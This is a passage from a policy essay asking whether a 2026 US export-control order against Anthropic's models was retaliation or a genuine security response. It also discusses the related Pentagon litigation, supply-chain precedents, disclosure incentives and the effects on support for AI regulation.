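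| Evidence of motive | The Pentagon's measures | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The day after Amodei's public refusal | The day after Amazon's chief executive told the White House about the flaw |
| Stated reasons | Anthropic's "arrogance" and its hostility in the press | Foreign military intelligence, the jailbreak and other security concerns |
| Breadth | Agencies and private business with no link to the military | Every foreign user, but only one company's models |
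| Other conduct | Officials also threatened to treat Claude as essential, and kept negotiating | Officials had threatened export controls before the flaw appeared, and lifted them after eighteen days |

The evidence that the June decision was retaliation is much weaker. The timing fits a security scare, and the stated reasons concern danger, though officials never settled on a single reason. Different people also made the decision, and Lin's findings about Trump, Hegseth and the Pentagon don't show what Lutnick or Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted. In the months between, according to Lin, the White House had been discussing ways to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

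The breadth of the June order looks more suspicious because officials left comparable models alone. CEPA, a Washington think tank, sees a clear pattern in how the government responds each time Anthropic declines a request. But that pattern doesn't prove a grudge, because a government without one would also get tougher with a company that refused to fix a dangerous flaw. The government and Anthropic also disagree about whether Anthropic refused.

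The return of the models doesn't settle the question either, though someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would probably have kept them offline longer. Lin considered a similar argument from the Pentagon, which said it wouldn't have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish the company's speech. She replied that officials could have wanted both a public punishment and a quiet deal afterwards. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick addressed his letter lifting the controls to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei. That suggests personal friction, but officials who truly feared the model might also have preferred to deal with someone other than Amodei.

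### A grudge and a real danger

Suppose a health inspector dislikes a restaurant's owner and finds rats in the kitchen. He would have given anyone else two days to get rid of them, but he closes this restaurant for three weeks. Any inspector would have made the owner deal with the rats, so the grudge accounts only for the difference between two days and three weeks.

The June order could have the same structure. The bypass and the underlying model's hacking skills were both real. Dislike of the company might explain why officials gave so little weight to its word, or why they didn't wait a few days for a repair. Its influence need not have been conscious, since people tend to believe bad news about someone they already distrust.

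The best way to tell the two apart would be to compare how officials treat similar companies. If a company on good terms with the White House had released a model as strong as Mythos with a similar flaw, and officials had given the company a week to fix it, that would be strong evidence of a grudge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest case, but nobody had reported a comparable jailbreak of it, and OpenAI did what officials asked.

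Documents would also help. A draft order from early June, before Amazon's finding, would show that officials had wanted controls for some other reason, though that reason might also have concerned security, such as their suspicions about China. An NSA assessment written before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June would count in the government's favour. Months of emails between Amodei and Michael came out in the Pentagon cases because the government had to defend itself in court. Anthropic never challenged the June order, so nothing comparable came out.

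The Pentagon's fear of sabotage is harder to believe than Commerce's fear of hackers. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA was using the preview version of Mythos and apparently kept it during the June shutdown. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was telling a court at the time that it couldn't trust Anthropic's software. The NSA's continued use of Mythos is consistent with a fear that outsiders would misuse it, but makes less sense if the Pentagon feared Anthropic itself.

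A regulator's grudge can harm safety even when the danger is real, because people who learn of the grudge may decide that the danger was invented and ignore the next restriction too. If the June order made safety look like a pretext, this is the most plausible way it did so, because the order came from an administration that a federal judge had already criticised in March for its treatment of Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, of the George Washington University Law School, told Breaking Defense that the order didn't change the legal basis of the two lawsuits but could help either side. Anthropic could call it more retaliation, and the government could call it proof that the company's products were dangerous.

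Anthropic's opponents have since used its own safety warnings in court. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned group urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing the company's statements about the threats from frontier AI. If such arguments work, people may see a developer's warnings as arguments for one side, however accurate they are.

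### The precedents that remain

*The Fable Fiasco* predicts that export controls will become a standing tool against any AI company that becomes inconvenient, whoever is president. Lutnick did keep the right to reimpose them on Anthropic. But officials withdrew the order before any court reviewed it, so it is a fairly weak legal precedent, and the next company may fight such an order.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the supply chain designation could do more lasting damage. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, makes a similar complaint and calls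 the ruling a troubling precedent. Anthropic and the association both have an interest in a narrow reading of the law, and the ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier only from its own work. Even so, a developer that builds refusals into its model is doing roughly what the majority treated as a risk. Safety regulators will often want such refusals, so a company that also wants military contracts could face conflicting demands.

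Officials have kept using supply chain powers. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the latest sign that these powers are becoming more important. A Chinese company is a more usual target for such powers, so the restrictions don't show that officials are copying their treatment of Anthropic.

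Lawyers are advising some businesses to plan for another shutdown. Spencer Fane told companies to write contracts that cover the sudden loss of a model through government action, and to consider requiring suppliers to show that they can switch to a substitute. This advice is sensible after what happened to companies that had built Fable 5 into their products, though lawyers have an interest in selling it.

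### Whether companies stopped cooperating

Cooperation with government testers formally increased, as Anthropic's promises and OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 show. Companies would be expected to cooperate under threat, so the increase is little evidence of how willing they were. A developer can still hand over a model without disclosing what it knows about the model's weaknesses.

Companies that find flaws in other companies' products have a new reason to hesitate before telling the government. A day after Amazon told officials about the bypass, a company it had invested in lost its two newest models. The next investor that finds a flaw may report it only to the developer. But a rival with no investment to protect may report flaws to the government more eagerly than before, and exaggerate them. If regulators tested each report before acting, companies would have less reason to fear reporting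 honestly or to exaggerate.

### What happened after June

For the most part, politicians and companies did not back away from regulation in the months after the order, which suggests that the order did not badly damage support for it. State governors signed further AI laws between July and September, and OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

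None of this shows that the June order increased support, or even that it did no harm, because these events may have had other causes. State bills usually take months to pass, so legislators had probably started on most of those laws before anyone had heard of Fable 5. OpenAI has its own reasons for wanting a national law, which could spare it from following different rules in different states. The accord can't be enforced in court, so a government might have signed it to avoid legislation.

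The security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July onwards are a rival explanation, and a better one for some events, such as Lieu's bill, which followed one of the incidents. News of the incidents would have increased demand for regulation whatever Lutnick had done in June. It could also have hidden a loss of support. If the order lowered support for regulation by 3 points and the incidents then raised it by 8, a September poll would show a gain of 5, and the order would look harmless.

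The best test would have been to ask the same question just before 12 June and again in the few weeks before the first incident became public. No such pair of polls appears to have been published. Two polls of ordinary size might have missed the effect anyway. With 1,000 people in each poll, a change of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. If a fifth of the public had heard of the order and a tenth of those people turned against regulation because of it, support would fall by only 2 points. Researchers could have learned more by describing the order to half of the people in a poll and then asking everyone about regulation.

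Opinion in Washington may matter more than opinion in the country, but this administration was never enthusiastic about oversight, so the June order can't have made it less so. *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that shortly before the order, the president dropped a planned 90-day testing window for frontier models after industry leaders objected, and settled for a voluntary 30 days.

### The case for a statute

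The order may have increased support for regulation by showing what officials do in an emergency when they have no proper law for it. People who rarely agree complained about the procedure. Spencer Fane argued that companies need rules instead of directives, and even Londoño, in his Cato Institute article, wanted a federal statute. Before June, opponents of regulation could hope that the government would leave AI companies alone if no new law passed, but that is now harder to believe.

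American surveillance law developed in a similar way. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the FBI and the NSA had spied on Americans, including Martin Luther King, for political reasons. Congress kept national security wiretaps but put them under court supervision. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 gave the government a clearer legal power to tap lines inside the United States, and in most cases required it to get a warrant from a special court first.

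But the surveillance scandal involved decades of abuse and a long public investigation, whereas Commerce lifted the June order before Congress had held a hearing on it. The people who now want a statute also want it for opposite reasons, Londoño to restrain officials and Anthropic to let them block a dangerous model.
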